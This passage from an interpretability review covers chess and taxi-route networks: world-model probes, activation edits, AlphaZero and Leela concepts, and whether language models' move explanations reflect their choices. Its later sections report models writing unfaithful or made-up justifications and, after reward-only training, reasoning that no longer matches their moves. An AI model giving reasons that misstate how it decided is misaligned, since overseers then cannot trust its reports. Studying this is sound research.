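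They therefore tested longer sequences. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, the same continuations are possible after both. Their compression test checks whether the network allows the same continuations after both routes. A companion test checks whether it distinguishes between routes that lead to different places. In chess, the compression test would use 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6 and 1.Nf3 Nc6 2.e4 e5, which lead to the same position. Davis and colleagues compared activations for such pairs and found that they became more similar from layer to layer. In the last layer, their cosine similarity was 0.70 higher than for unrelated positions.

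The taxi networks did badly on these tests. Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed a street map from the networks' routes, and it contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that don't exist. When detours forced a network off its usual route, it often failed to reach the destination. Vafa and colleagues concluded that the networks were very far from recovering the real map. MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* (2024) said the networks could give near-perfect directions without an accurate internal map.

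Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside the same networks and reached a different conclusion about the one trained on random walks through the streets. For each intersection, they averaged the activations over many visits and subtracted the overall average to get a direction. They then used these directions to read the taxi's location on new rides. For 99.6% of intersections, they identified the location correctly on at least 90% of visits. A separate probe correctly identified which intersection a turn leads to in 89% of cases.

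They then tested whether the network uses this information. They picked two intersections that were each one turn away from the destination but required different turns, drove the taxi to one, and edited the activations so that the taxi seemed to be at the other. The network then chose the correct turn for the other intersection in 93% of cases. It did so in 8% of cases when the edit used the activation direction for a random intersection, and never without an edit.

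### How the taxi gets lost

Beckmann and colleagues found that the network sometimes loses track of its position on the map, which could explain why it makes impossible turns even if it has a good map and uses it. The network represents 4,516 intersections, but most of the variation between their representations lies in only 244 dimensions, so it can't give each intersection a direction at right angles to all the others. The directions overlap (this is called superposition), so a signal for one intersection also produces weaker signals for others.

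Suppose that the signal for the true intersection has strength $w$, and that the direction of a wrong intersection is at an angle $\theta$ to it. The signal for the wrong one is then $w\cos\theta + n$, where $n$ is noise from everything else in the activations. The wrong intersection becomes stronger than the true one when

$$n > w(1-\cos\theta).$$

When $\cos\theta$ is 0.65, the noise must exceed 175 if $w$ is 500, but only 87.5 if $w$ falls to 250. Among thousands of wrong intersections, at least one is likely to get much more noise than average.

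The true signal becomes especially weak when the taxi has made at least 60 turns and is still at least 20 turns from its destination. This almost never happened in training, where the typical ride began nine turns from its destination. In the rides used to reconstruct the map, the typical distance was 32 turns. On these reconstruction rides, 5.4% of the network's steps met both conditions, but those steps produced 57% of the impossible turns.

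Many such errors are harmless because intersections with the same possible turns tend to have similar directions. If the network confuses two of them, its next turn is usually still possible. It can then recover its location from its record of recent intersections.

Beckmann and colleagues pushed the activations towards a wrong intersection to confirm that this kind of confusion causes impossible turns. In up to 48% of cases, the network then chose a turn that was impossible at the taxi's real location. All of these turns were possible at the wrong intersection.

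They also tried to repair the network by strengthening the signal for the true intersection in layer 11 after every turn. The table compares the repaired network with the original and with others, including two smaller networks from Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*.

| Network | Intersections read reliably (%) | Rides without an impossible turn (%) | Destination reached despite detours (%) | Compression score |
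|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 12.7 | 71.7 | 0.0 | 0.10 |
| Shortest routes, varied for traffic | 17.1 | 74.7 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Random walks | 99.6 | 91.5 | 63.1 | 0.52 |
| Random walks, true location strengthened | – | 97.3 | 71.9 | 0.69 |
| Random walks, smaller network | 99.7 | 96.7 | 77.5 | 0.52 |
| Random walks, smaller network, extra training task | 99.9 | 97.3 | 78.5 | 0.56 |

The repair removed about two thirds of the rides with impossible turns but helped less with detours. It helps find the cause but is not a practical fix, because the researchers had to supply the taxi's true location at every step. Still, supplying the location should not have helped this much if the network had no usable map.

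In 146 pairs of routes, the activations gave the correct shared intersection at the end of both routes every time, yet 94 of the pairs failed the compression test. They failed because the network got lost later, on the continuations, so the test measured something other than what its designers intended. When Beckmann and colleagues kept the routes the same and only moved the destination further away, the average score fell from 0.98 to 0.17.

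The first two rows of the table support Vafa and colleagues. Networks trained on shortest routes have much poorer internal maps and almost never handle detours. The figures for reading intersections depend partly on the method. A trained probe read the first network's location correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the averaged directions. But edits worked less often with the probe's directions than with the averaged ones, which is further evidence that the best direction for reading a fact may not be the best one for changing it.

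The two studies also use different standards. Vafa and colleagues count a map as recovered only if the network can produce all possible routes and no impossible ones. Even the repaired network fails by this standard. Their warning that near-perfect directions can hide serious weaknesses is still correct. But their reconstructed map shows only which routes the network produces, so the strange streets on it are not evidence that the network represents such streets internally.

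Teoh and colleagues explain that ordinary training does not ensure that a transformer keeps track of its situation, because it can look up any earlier token instead of maintaining a compact summary of the past. They added a task in which a small helper network predicts the transformer's next activations from its current ones and the next token. This requires the current activations to contain everything from the past that matters for the future.

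In the taxi networks, this raised the accuracy of the probe for where streets lead from 82% to 95% and more than halved the share of steps at which the network lost its place. The results on detours hardly changed. Both smaller networks also went through the training data six times, while the large one went through it only once, which may be why the smaller ones did better.

### Unused board or lost place?

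The studies suggest two explanations for why a chess network makes an illegal move even though a probe can read the board from its internal state. Balogh and Jelasity think the network represents the board correctly but doesn't use that representation to choose its move. Alternatively, if chess networks are like the taxi network, they use the board, but the signal for the right position is sometimes too weak to override the signals for wrong ones.

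The edits in middle layers are strong evidence that chess networks use their boards at least sometimes. But most of these edits were made in positions from ordinary games, while the attacks succeed most often in unusual ones. A network might use its board in familiar positions and rely on something else in unfamiliar ones.

Balogh and Jelasity's finding that most illegal moves were also illegal on the probe's board may not favour their explanation, because a similar pattern appears in the taxi network, which does use its map. In 24% of its impossible turns, the true intersection still had the strongest signal, so a probe would have reported the right location. Weaker signals for wrong intersections caused the turn, and removing this noise cut the probability of an impossible turn by 90% in these cases. A chess probe also reports only the most likely content of each square, so the network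 may be acting partly on a weaker signal for a pawn on a square the probe reads as empty.

An experiment based on the taxi repair could help decide between the explanations. Researchers could strengthen the correct board in the middle layers of a chess network while an attacker tries to provoke illegal moves. This should reduce illegal moves if the network uses its board but the signal is weak, and make no difference if the network does not use the board. The extra training in Balogh and Jelasity's study does not test this, because it only required the board to be readable in the last layer.

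A chess network could also fail this test because chess is more complicated than driving. In the taxi network, the signal for an intersection directly favours the turns that are possible there. A chess network must work out its legal moves from many squares at once, accounting for pins, checks and blocked lines. If it does so with local rules like Othello-GPT's, it may represent the board correctly, use that representation, and still lack the rule that a particular position requires. The many attempts to move blocked pieces would fit this explanation. Strengthening the board representation would not supply a missing rule, but the network should still respond to other edits in the same position, such as removing the piece it was about to move.

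## Are tactics and strategic concepts represented too?

Even a network that represents every piece on the right square still has to work out that a knight is pinned or that White has more space. Most research on whether networks do this concerns programs that only play chess, such as AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero. Their networks take in a position and output move probabilities and an evaluation. They use no words, so researchers can test whether their internal state includes a pin, but not whether they describe one correctly. They also receive the whole board as input, so they don't have to track the pieces. Chess-GPT, by contrast, is a language model, but the only language it has learned is chess notation.

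### When AlphaZero acquired human concepts

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, tested whether its network had still learned concepts that people use. They defined a concept as any function that a program can compute from a position. Some concepts were the parts that the chess engine Stockfish 8 adds up to evaluate a position, such as mobility, king safety and threats. They wrote another 116 themselves, including forks, pins and features of the pawn structure.

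They computed each concept's value in up to 100,000 positions from human games and trained a linear probe to predict it from the activations of one layer. Each layer has 16,384 activations, so they penalised large weights, which forces the probe to rely on only a few of them. On new positions, they scored the predictions $\hat c$ by

$$r^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (c-\hat c)^2}{\sum (c-\bar c)^2},$$

which is 1 for a perfect probe and 0 for one that always answers with the average value $\bar c$. They repeated this for all 20 layers and for versions of the network saved over a million training steps.

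The input already determines whether a knight is pinned, so no layer can add information about it. A probe can only show that the network has put the information into a form that is easy to read. McGrath and colleagues therefore also trained probes on the input, and found that many concepts were easier to read from the network's activations than from the input.

Many concepts began to show up after about 32,000 training steps, when AlphaZero's choice of opening moves was also changing quickly. For Stockfish's total score, $r^2$ stayed low for the first 16,000 steps, but from 64,000 steps on it was above 0.75 after layer 10. A second training run gave similar results. When McGrath and colleagues used the concepts to predict AlphaZero's own evaluations, material mattered most early in training, and king safety and mobility became important only later.

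In 12 of the positions with the largest errors, the probe predicted a better score for White than Stockfish gave. Black's queen could be taken in all 12. Stockfish's scoring function can ignore this because its search plays out the capture, but AlphaZero's network apparently takes it into account.

Threats and material imbalance were easiest to read in early layers and became much harder to read later. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) found a similar pattern in another move-playing network, which has 270 million parameters and plays at grandmaster level without search. Its early layers encoded concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but its deeper layers did so with only 50–65%. The study interprets this as a drift away from human concepts. But accuracy could also fall because the network has already used the information about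 who controls the centre and no longer needs it to choose a move.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

A probe can only find concepts that somebody has already defined. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for concepts in AlphaZero that human players might not have. In a game, AlphaZero combines its network with a search. They took positions where two versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves, and compared the line of play that the search chose with worse lines that it had examined. They then looked for a direction $v$ in the activations that separated the two:

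$$\min \lVert v\rVert_1 \quad\text{such that}\quad v\cdot z_t^+ \ge v\cdot z_t^- \text{ at every step } t.$$

Here $z_t^+$ and $z_t^-$ are the activations after $t$ steps of the chosen line and of a worse line. Minimising $\lVert v\rVert_1$, the sum of the absolute weights, keeps the direction simple. The inequality reverses for concepts that the chosen line avoids.

Many of these directions apply to only one position or match a familiar concept, so Schut and colleagues filtered them. They first tried to teach each concept to an earlier version of AlphaZero, which rarely found the final version's moves in the relevant positions. They trained it on some of these positions and tested whether it found the moves in others. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They then dropped 27.1% of the rest because these could be reconstructed from human games at least as well as from AlphaZero's,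 which left fewer than 2% of the original candidates.

Four grandmasters, three of them rated above 2700, then tried to learn some of these concepts. Each solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's calculations for the same puzzles, and then solved new puzzles. An answer counted as correct if it was AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before (%) | Correct after (%) |
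|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 42 |
| 2 | 33 | 58 |
| 3 | 25 | 42 |
| 4 | 38 | 44 |

These percentages are 13 correct answers out of 52 before and 24 after. All four improved, but there was no comparison group, so they may have learned the concepts, or just become better at guessing what AlphaZero would play, or the second set of puzzles may have been easier. Schut and colleagues did include a comparison for the network they taught. It learned much less from randomly chosen AlphaZero positions than from positions selected for the concept.

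In one puzzle, AlphaZero plays its bishop to g5 to provoke a pawn move to h6, then retreats the bishop to e3. The pawn move weakens Black's king enough for White to sacrifice the queen later. The grandmaster moved the bishop straight to e3. This grandmaster found none of AlphaZero's plans in the concept's first four puzzles and two in the next four. With another concept, playing for space while behind in material, a grandmaster found AlphaZero's move before the lesson but missed the one in a new puzzle afterwards.

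AlphaZero outputs only moves and evaluations, so Schut and colleagues wrote the descriptions of the concepts, such as improving one's own pieces while restricting the opponent's. The teaching could therefore succeed even if a description was wrong.

### Looking ahead without a search

Leela Chess Zero also normally combines a network with a search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines the network alone, which is rated above 2600 on Lichess even without search. The network is a transformer that processes each of the 64 squares as a language model processes a token, so every square has its own activations.

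Jenner and colleagues investigated whether Leela represents its own later move when it chooses the current one. In one of their puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn has to capture it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. The knight move makes sense only because of the rook move two plies later. From 900,000 Lichess puzzles, they selected 22,500 that Leela solved but a smaller version did not, since these were less likely to have an obvious solution.

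For each puzzle, they made a small change to the position that affected Leela's choice but hardly affected the smaller network's. They then ran Leela on the original position but replaced one square's activations in one layer with those from the changed position, a method called activation patching. If this makes the correct move much less likely, that square held information the network needed.

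In layer 10, patching the square where the third ply lands (h4 in the example) reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability from 50% to 13%. For comparison, Jenner and colleagues took the largest effect in each puzzle among the other squares, excluding the first move's landing square and the square they had changed. This effect averaged only 0.55, enough to lower 50% to 37%. The squares of the opponent's reply were not similarly important, and the researchers are unsure why.

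The network scores a move from the activations of its two squares, so information about h4 can raise the knight move's score only if it reaches g6. One attention head in layer 12 often carries this information. Removing that head's connection between the corresponding squares reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. A probe also predicted the third ply from the activations with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for an untrained network.

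A commenter on the blog version of *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* suggested that the network may recognise patterns that span several moves instead of looking ahead. For example, it could have learned that a knight move to g6 is often good when the king is on h8 and a rook can reach the h-file. Such a pattern could make h4 important too.

Another of Jenner and colleagues' experiments makes this less likely to be the whole explanation. Some of Leela's attention heads each follow the moves of one type of piece. The researchers took the heads for the piece moved on the third ply and blocked them from carrying information out of the square where it lands. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles that continued beyond that ply. Blocking the heads for other types of piece in the same way had little effect. The network therefore seems to use general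 machinery to work out what a piece would do on its future square, although it may also use memorised patterns.

Jenner and colleagues call this look-ahead rather than search, because they did not test whether Leela compares several lines. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) found evidence that it does compare them, and that it processes positions up to seven moves ahead, though this depends heavily on the position. *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2025) examined which move each layer of Leela favoured. Middle layers sometimes favoured the correct solution of a puzzle, but later layers replaced it with a safer move, so a wrong move doesn't always mean that the network failed to find the right one.

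### The knight-fork head that wasn't

Changing a network's activations usually gives stronger evidence than a probe, but it can also mislead. *Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* found a direction for absolute pins in the 270-million-parameter network. Changing the activations along this direction altered the network's evaluations, but the study's placebo direction, which represents any alignment of a king with a bishop, rook or queen, had a larger effect. The network's recommended move rarely changed.

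A 2026 series of posts by David Litman shows how convincing such evidence can look before the right control is run. The posts study the smallest version of Maia-3, a chess network that imitates human players of a chosen rating. For *When does a chess transformer see a knight fork*, Litman collected 500 positions where a knight could attack the king and queen at once, and calculated the score that each layer's activations would give the fork. The score usually jumped after the attention heads of layer 5.

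In *Fork around and find out part 2*, Litman removed the output of one head at a time. Removing head 5 of layer 5 lowered the fork's score by 2.94 on average and displaced the fork as the network's first choice in 62 of 100 positions. Removing any other head in that layer lowered the score by at most 0.14 and displaced the fork in at most 11. Head 5 therefore seemed to be the head that detects forks.

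But every position in the test involved a knight move. In *Fork around and find out part 3*, Litman tried 250 positions where a pawn forks the king and queen. Removing the head changed the score by only 0.10 in these positions, and in the opposite direction. The head also affected knight moves that were not forks. It supported good moves and counted against bad ones, especially those that attacked nothing new. Litman concluded that the earlier causal evidence had given "a spurious picture of the head", and renamed it a "knight move auditor".

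The second post correctly showed that the network needs this head to play knight forks. The mistake was to infer what the head represents from cases where every fork was also a strong knight move.

The new name is also uncertain, because Litman called a move good if the network itself ranked it first, and bad if the network gave it a probability of at most 2%. A head that contributes to these rankings will tend to support good moves and oppose bad ones, whatever it represents. That tendency can't easily explain why the head opposes bad quiet moves almost three times as strongly as bad attacking ones, so this difference is better evidence for Litman's interpretation.

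The posts also used only a high rating setting. In a later study, *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026), Litman raised the setting from 700 to 2500 without changing the network's weights. The attention heads that mattered for knight forks were on average 0.88 layers deeper at the higher setting, and those for forks by other pieces were just over half a layer deeper. Litman had predicted that tactics would appear in earlier layers at higher ratings. A head's role at one setting may therefore not carry over to another.

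### Player skill in Chess-GPT

Chess-GPT was trained to predict people's moves, and an estimate of the players' skill helps it do so. Its training games did not include ratings. Karvonen trained a probe on the network's activations from moves 25 to 35 to distinguish players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050. The probe was 90.5% accurate on the larger network, compared with 69.3% on an untrained one.

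Karvonen also computed a direction for skill by subtracting the average activations in weak players' games from those in strong players' games. The table shows the larger network's win rate against Stockfish's lowest level when Karvonen added or subtracted a skill direction.

| Start of the game | Unchanged (%) | Skill added (%) | Skill subtracted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 69.6 | 72.3 | 11.9 |
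| After 20 random moves | 16.7 | 43.2 | 5.9 |

More than 98% of the network's moves were still legal, so a general breakdown in its play does not explain the lower win rates. Karvonen suggests that the network treats a random opening as a sign of weak players and predicts weak moves to match. If so, the network can play better than its moves after such an opening suggest.

### Features without labels

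Sparse autoencoders, which Cao and colleagues used in their detector of illegal moves, can look for concepts that nobody has listed in advance. They approximate the activations $x$ as a sum of directions $d_i$, called features:

$$x \approx \hat x = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i, \qquad f_i(x)\ge 0.$$

In the standard version, training minimises $\lVert x-\hat x\rVert_2 + \lambda\lVert f(x)\rVert_1$. The first term penalises errors in the copy, and the second penalises using many features at once. Researchers hope that each feature will then stand for one recognisable thing.

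Nobody has a complete list of what a language model represents when it processes ordinary text, so it is hard to tell whether an autoencoder has found the right features. In a board game, a program can at least list every piece on every square. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* trained over 500 autoencoders on each of Chess-GPT and Othello-GPT and scored them in two ways. Coverage is the average F1 score of the best single feature for each fact on the list, such as a knight on f3. Board reconstruction selects the features that indicate a fact with at least 95% precision in 1,000 games and measures how well they fill in the board in another 1,000.

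Some features tracked more than single squares. One was active when a rook threatened a queen, wherever the two pieces stood. Many others only tracked characters in the text. Both scores depend on the researchers' list of concepts, so a feature for a useful concept they hadn't thought of would not count toward either score.

The choice of autoencoder can also matter. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found no significant differences between several types on Chess-GPT. But when Cao and colleagues compared eight types on Othello-GPT, with similar numbers of active features, board reconstruction scores ranged from 0.464 to 0.938. A network may therefore represent a fact even if a particular autoencoder has no feature for it.

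In a five-day project, *Interpretability of SAE Features Representing Check in ChessGPT*, Kutasov and Steinberg examined 30 features that had scored as perfect detectors of whether the player to move is in check. Some were more specific, such as one that responded to checks by a knight and another that responded to checks by a rook or queen from above the king. Artificially activating all 30 raised the network's score for "K", the letter that begins a king move, so the features do influence its moves.

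Kutasov and Steinberg then deleted only the "+" after a checking move. White was still in check, but the 30 features almost never became active. They had scored perfectly because check and "+" always occur together in ordinary records.

The network must have a way of representing check that doesn't depend on seeing the "+", because it predicts the sign correctly about 97% of the time before the sign appears. Without the sign, the network's probability of playing a legal move fell from nearly 100% to about 60%, which is still higher than Kutasov and Steinberg would expect if it ignored the check. The missing sign may also mislead the network, since in its training data a move without a "+" never gave check.

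## Do a model's explanations of a move reflect how it chose the move?

Leela and Chess-GPT play moves without explaining them. A general-purpose language model can give a reason for every move, but that reason may not reflect how the model chose the move, even if it sounds convincing or is right about the board.

Suppose a model playing Black in the Ruy Lopez line 3...a6 4.Bxc6 dxc6 5.Nxe5 chooses 5...Qd4 and writes, "The queen attacks the knight and the pawn on e4, so Black wins the pawn back." This explanation is plausible, because a chess player would accept it as a reason for the move. It is also correct, because its claims about the board are true. But it is faithful only if the double attack led the model to choose the move. If the model played 5...Qd4 because it usually comes next in the games the model was trained on, the explanation is correct but unfaithful.

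The model might instead write, "The queen stands well in the centre because White cannot chase it away." This is also plausible but false, since 6.Nf3 attacks the queen. If the model overlooked 6.Nf3 and chose the move for this reason, the explanation is faithful but incorrect.

A program can check whether an explanation describes the board correctly, as ACT-Eval does. An explanation also implies that the model chose the move because of the facts it cites, which analyzing the position cannot confirm.

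A model can choose a good move and still explain it incorrectly. In an example from *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?* (Parfenova, 2026), a language model had to find White's best move in a drawn pawn ending. It chose the right move, a pawn to h4, but wrongly explained that the move begins a winning plan.

### Recovering the move from its explanation

Parfenova reasoned that a faithful explanation should contain enough information to identify the move. To test for this, she collected explanations from six models for 200 Lichess endgame puzzles. Most of the analysis concerns GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, which explained its moves in three styles: briefly, with calculations, and as a teacher would. A program masked the explanations by deleting chess notation and other direct mentions of the move. Another model, the decoder, then had to name the move from the position and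 the masked explanation.

When GPT-4.1-mini decoded its own explanations, its first guess was the move it had originally generated in 38% to 40% of cases, depending on the style. It named the correct move in 6% to 9%. When other models decoded the explanations, they recovered the generated move less often, with Llama-3.3-70B at 7% to 8% and Qwen3-32B at 6% to 10%.

The low figure for the correct move is weak evidence about the explanations, because GPT-4.1-mini had solved only 7% to 9.5% of the puzzles. Even a decoder that always recovered the generated move would have named the correct one just as rarely.

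The 38–40% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often GPT-4.1-mini would pick the same move again from the position alone. Parfenova ran this control only with the other two decoders, on 50 of the puzzles. The table shows how often their first guess matched the generated move.

| What the decoder received | Llama-3.3-70B (%) | Qwen3-32B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Position only | 4.7 | 0.7 |
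| Masked explanation only | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Position and masked explanation | 7.3 | 2.0 |
| Position and more heavily masked explanation | 7.3 | 2.7 |
| Position and explanation from another puzzle | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| Position and unmasked explanation | 68.0 | 73.7 |

For Llama, the masked explanations raised the number of recovered moves from 7 to 11 out of about 150, which could be chance. The unmasked explanations evidently conveyed mostly the name of the move.

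But the decoders were also very weak. A random guess among 20 legal moves would be right 5% of the time, and neither decoder did better than that from the position alone. Llama returned a readable move in only 51% of these cases and Qwen in 38%, and Parfenova counted the rest as failures. A strong chess player might have recovered many more moves from the same masked text.

The masking also causes problems. The standard version left words such as "promotion", which indicate a pawn move, in 57% of a sample of explanations. The heavier version removes these words and all squares, but it can also remove the reasons for the move. Without its pieces and squares, the explanation of 5...Qd4 would contain little more than the claim that Black attacks two things and wins one back, so it could be completely faithful and still not identify the move.

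High recovery would not show that an explanation is faithful either. A model could choose a move out of habit and then describe the move's advantages so clearly that every decoder recovers the move. Recoverability measures how well a text communicates a move, and Parfenova treats it only as indirect evidence of faithfulness.

The models in this study are also much weaker at chess than current frontier models. GPT-4.1-mini's moves were legal in 42% to 59% of puzzles, and four of the other five models averaged below 7%. By comparison, Bhaskar and colleagues estimate Gemini 3.1 Pro's Lichess rating at 2201. A model that calculates well may have better reasons to report, so the recovery rates may not apply to stronger models.

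### Misleading explanations and stock phrases

Parfenova also tested whether explanations change which moves a model prefers. She gave Qwen2.5-32B a position, with or without one of GPT-4.1-mini's explanations, and scored every legal move by its probability as the next piece of text. A move written as "e5e6" can consist of several tokens $t_1, \dots, t_n$, so its score is

$$\text{score}(m) = \sum_{k=1}^{n} \log P(t_k \mid \text{position}, \text{explanation}, t_1, \dots, t_{k-1}).$$

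The table shows how often a move was among the three with the highest scores, averaged over the three styles of explanation.

| Text added to the position | Correct move in top three (%) | Explained move in top three (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39 | 20 |
| Heavily masked explanation | 38 | 28 |
| Unmasked explanation | 37 | 51 |
| Explanation from another puzzle | 26 | 21 |

Unmasked explanations made Qwen favour the move they named but did not help it find the correct one. Explanations from other puzzles made it rank the correct move lower. The drop was 16 percentage points (eight of the 50 puzzles) for brief explanations and 18 points (nine puzzles) for those with calculations. The 6-point drop for the teaching style may be noise, because the figure without any explanation also varied by 6 points between the three sets of runs.

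Extra text in the prompt probably doesn't explain the larger drops on its own, because masked explanations of the right puzzle had no such effect. An irrelevant explanation can therefore influence a model's preferences if it sounds like chess. But this result concerns how Qwen responds to explanations, so it doesn't show how GPT-4.1-mini chose its moves.

Parfenova then checked whether explanations used the usual vocabulary for a type of ending, such as "promotion" and "opposition" (a stand-off between the kings) in pawn endings. In those endings, GPT-4.1-mini recovered its own move from 55% of the explanations that used such words and 26% of those that did not. The moves were correct in 14% of cases with the words and 11% without them. In rook endings, the model recovered its move from 52% of explanations with the expected words and 40% of those without them, but the moves were correct less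 often with the words (9%) than without them (14%).

These differences in correctness are too small to interpret, because the explanations without the expected words contained only three correct moves in pawn endings and five in rook endings. Recovery may have been better partly because the masking left "promotion" in the text. When Parfenova controlled for other features of the puzzles and explanations, she found no reliable link between the expected words and recovery.

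Stock phrases can also hide that an explanation has little to do with the board. Kshirsagar (2026), in *The Weight of Silence*, trained a language model on chess explanations and found that it often announced checkmate where there was none. It justified these false claims in nearly the same words on unrelated boards. The justifications had an average text similarity of 0.68, compared with 0.27 for the model's explanations of real moves.

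### Deleting the reasons

A more direct test of faithfulness is to delete a model's reasons and see whether its move changes. This is possible with reasoning models, which write out their analysis before they move. Chen, Li and colleagues ran this test in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026), using three models playing four-in-a-row, where players take turns filling any empty square on a 4×9 board. They always deleted the paragraphs that announced the final decision, so that the model could not copy it.

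Deleting the analysis of the chosen move as well changed the move in 32%, 39% and 60% of turns for the three models. Deleting the largest analysis of a rejected move changed it in at most 1.2%. When Chen and colleagues then restored only the paragraphs about the model's own candidate move, and not those about the opponent's replies, the models chose a different move from their original one in only 2.5% to 4.5% of turns. Restoring the paragraphs about the opponent's replies too lowered this rate by at most 2.1 percentage points.

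The models therefore wrote about what the opponent might do next but hardly used it to choose their moves. If a model explained a move by saying that the opponent would have to block on a certain square, the explanation could be correct but would probably not reflect how the model chose the move.

It is less clear whether the restored paragraphs worked because of the reasons they gave. They also named the move, and Parfenova's unmasked explanations show how strongly naming a move can push a model to choose it. Researchers could separate the two effects by keeping the move's name and replacing the reasons with bad ones.

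Training can also weaken the link between a model's analysis and its moves. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, taught two small models to estimate the winning chances of several candidate moves before choosing one. They then rewarded the models only for the quality of the final move. The share of puzzles solved rose from about 21% to over 53%, but the models' choices matched their own estimates less often. One model chose the move it rated highest 98% of the time before this training and 31% of the time afterwards, so its stated comparison could not have decided most of its moves after the training.

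When the researchers also rewarded correct claims in the analysis, both models chose the move they rated highest about 98% of the time and solved just as many puzzles. This consistency does not prove that the analysis is faithful, because a model could choose a move first and then write estimates that support it.

Whether a model's reasoning matches its move also depends on the examples used in training. In *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026) trained one model to name the best move immediately and another to write out a sequence of best moves, then used reinforcement learning to improve both models' play. The first model's reasoning often had little to do with its move. In one example, it discussed moving the king to f2 and making the rooks more active, then played b2b3, which it had not mentioned. The second model's reasoning mostly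 continued to match its moves.

In this study, a language model scored how well the reasoning matched the moves. Its scores correlated with those of two human graders at 0.68 and 0.43, so they are only a rough guide. The judge was also given only the text, so it could fail to detect that the tested model had made up a well-written explanation after choosing the move.

### Putting an engine's strategy into words

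Researchers can compare a description of a chess engine's strategy with the moves it would play, because they can query the engine in any position. Cui, Ling and Ng (2026), in *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language*, call writing such descriptions "strategy verbalization". The description should be short but still let a reader find the engine's moves, even when the opponent varies its replies.

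The program starts from a chess puzzle and records the engine's best move, the opponent's three best replies, the engine's answer to each, and so on until the puzzle ends. A language model turns this tree of moves into a short text. Another language model or a person then plays the puzzle with the text available. Stockfish evaluates the final position, and Lichess's formula converts the evaluation into a chance of winning.

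At each of the opponent's turns, the test tries three replies and continues with the one the reader answers worst, so a reader needs to know more than the main line to do well. The table gives the average winning chances on 100 Lichess puzzles with two OpenAI models, o3 and gpt-oss-120b, as readers.

| What the reader received | o3 as reader (%) | gpt-oss-120b as reader (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Position only | 62.2 | 19.5 |
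| Theme keywords, such as "fork" | 61.1 | 32.0 |
| Description by o3 | 81.3 | 58.0 |
| Description by gpt-oss-120b | 79.5 | 61.9 |
| The tree of moves | 85.1 | 60.2 |
| Engine's own play, for comparison | 87.7 | 87.7 |

The descriptions helped both readers about as much as the tree did. Keywords alone did not help o3, because a player can know that a puzzle contains a fork without knowing which move to make.

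Cui and colleagues also recruited 30 students to play puzzles from a children's book of chess tactics. The students averaged 44% without a description, 51% with one by o3 and 53% with the book's solution, while the engine scored 72%. When the opponent always played the engine's preferred reply, the students scored 60% with o3's descriptions and 57% with the book's. This may mean that o3 is better at conveying the main line and the book at conveying the alternatives, but these gaps are small compared with the differences between players.

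A description can be useful even if it is partly false. In one puzzle, White captures a knight on d5 with the queen, lets Black take the queen, then wins Black's queen with a knight fork. o3 gave the right moves but said the queen captures a pawn. A reader who follows the moves still solves the puzzle, so the score does not reflect the error.

The result depends on the reader, as with Parfenova's decoders. Cui and colleagues repeated the experiment with Xiangqi, or Chinese chess, which o3 plays much worse. o3 scored 8% from the position alone and 45% with the tree of moves, while the engine scored 65%. If o3 had simply followed the tree, its score should have been much closer to the engine's. It seems to have relied partly on its own judgement, so a poor score does not always mean the description was poor.

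Cui and colleagues count a description as faithful if it preserves the engine's moves. The tree does not record which alternatives the engine considered for its own side or why it rejected them, so the language model has to supply the reasons itself. A reader could therefore reproduce all the moves from the description and still be wrong about why the engine chose them.

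## Can a model represent the right answer and state the wrong one?

A model that explains a chess move badly may not have represented a better reason. Statements of plain fact about the board are easier to test against the model's internal state. For example, a model may write that the queen attacks the bishop even though its internal state represents a pawn between them.

Researchers often say that models that represent the right answer but state a wrong one "know more than they show". In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained classifiers on a model's activations to detect false statements. Hadas Orgad and colleagues later probed the tokens that contain a model's answer, and reported that models sometimes encode the correct answer while writing a wrong one. In 2025, Zorik Gekhman and colleagues scored candidate answers to factual questions from the model's activations and from its output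 probabilities. Scoring from the activations did better, with a relative gap of 40%.

"Know" means little more here than that a classifier could read the right answer from the activations.

### Facts about a described scene

In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) tried to read whole facts from a language model's internal state, rather than a single true-or-false signal. Given a text in which Greg is a nurse and Laura is a physicist, their propositional probes should output exactly those two facts.

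One set of probes identifies names, occupations and other properties from the activations of individual words, but it doesn't show whether Greg or Laura is the nurse. A second step compares the words' activations along a small set of directions, called the binding subspace, where those for "Greg" resemble those for "nurse" but not those for "physicist". The probes were trained on simple template sentences, but they also worked on short stories and Spanish translations with the same content.

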